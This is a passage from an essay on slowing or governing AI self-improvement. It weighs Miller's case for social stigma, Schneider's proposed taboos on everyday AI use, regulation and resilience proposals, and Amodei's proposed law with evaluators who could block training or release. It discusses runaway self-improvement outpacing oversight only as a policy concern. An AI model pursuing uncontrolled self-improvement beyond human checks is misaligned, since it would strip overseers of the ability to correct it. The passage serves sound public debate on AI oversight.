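In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the most direct argument for the power of stigma. He argued that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence could provoke a worldwide moral backlash, which could slow AI more than regulations or a formal moratorium. He described how a backlash would work, but in that essay he took no position on whether it would be good.

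In Miller's account, people treat moral disgrace as contagious. Talented researchers would leave first, because they are used to high status and could easily find other work in computing. Investors would follow, to avoid association with a disreputable industry. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, legal advice and even catering would then refuse to deal with AI companies, and governments could pass laws that had seemed impossible.

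Miller supports the last step with two examples, gas and human cloning, which he thinks stigma made fairly easy to ban. Neither fits very well, because the first ban on gas came before any gas attack, and condemnation of cloning never produced a worldwide treaty.

Events since 2023 have not favored the stigma Miller describes. More than a billion people use AI, and Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 broke records. Such a stigma would also fall on the whole field, including the people trying to make AI controllable. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to forbid only uncontrolled self-improvement, because the researchers most sensitive to disgrace may be the ones most worth keeping.

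In *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider tentatively suggests five taboos on everyday uses of AI, not on self-improvement. People should not pass on raw AI output or ask for more attention than they give. They should not give chatbots humanlike names, promote a project before another person has joined it, or require workers and students to automate themselves. Schneider admits that he may not stand behind all five.

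Schneider's general argument still applies to the companies. People who use AI heavily often insist that they are too careful to fall into its traps, when others can see that they aren't. Schneider thinks taboos look excessive because they allow for this weakness of judgment. Some religions, for example, guarded against idolatry by banning all statues, including those nobody worshipped. An executive who promises to automate research "very carefully" may be making the same mistake as these users, and a rule with a wide safety margin would not depend on executives judging their own carefulness correctly.

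Schneider also insists that a taboo needs sanctions, even mild ones. A colleague who sends a chatbot's answer as his own advice loses some respect, but a laboratory that hands more of its research to AI faces no comparable sanction.

### Rules and resilience instead

Several critics prefer other measures to a taboo. Kaplan wants regulators to test and approve powerful systems and restrict harmful uses. He thinks a general ban would also block vaccines and other protections. Kapoor and his co-authors favor reforming institutions, and they call society's ability to withstand AI's harms the most neglected defense. These measures would be worth having even if runaway self-improvement is impossible. They would work least well in the case Good described, where the system changes faster than institutions can respond.

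Amodei's proposed law is partly meant to close that gap. Besides a waiting period and embedded evaluators, it would require risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. According to Parekh's summary, government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or even training. At certain capability levels, a company would also have to show matching gains in safety before continuing.

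A law of this kind could restrain companies whose leaders felt no shame, and legislators could revise its thresholds as they learned more. But it also leaves full self-improvement open to negotiation. Amodei believes people can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company's continuing judgment of the risks, and a taboo is supposed to prevent that kind of case-by-case weighing.
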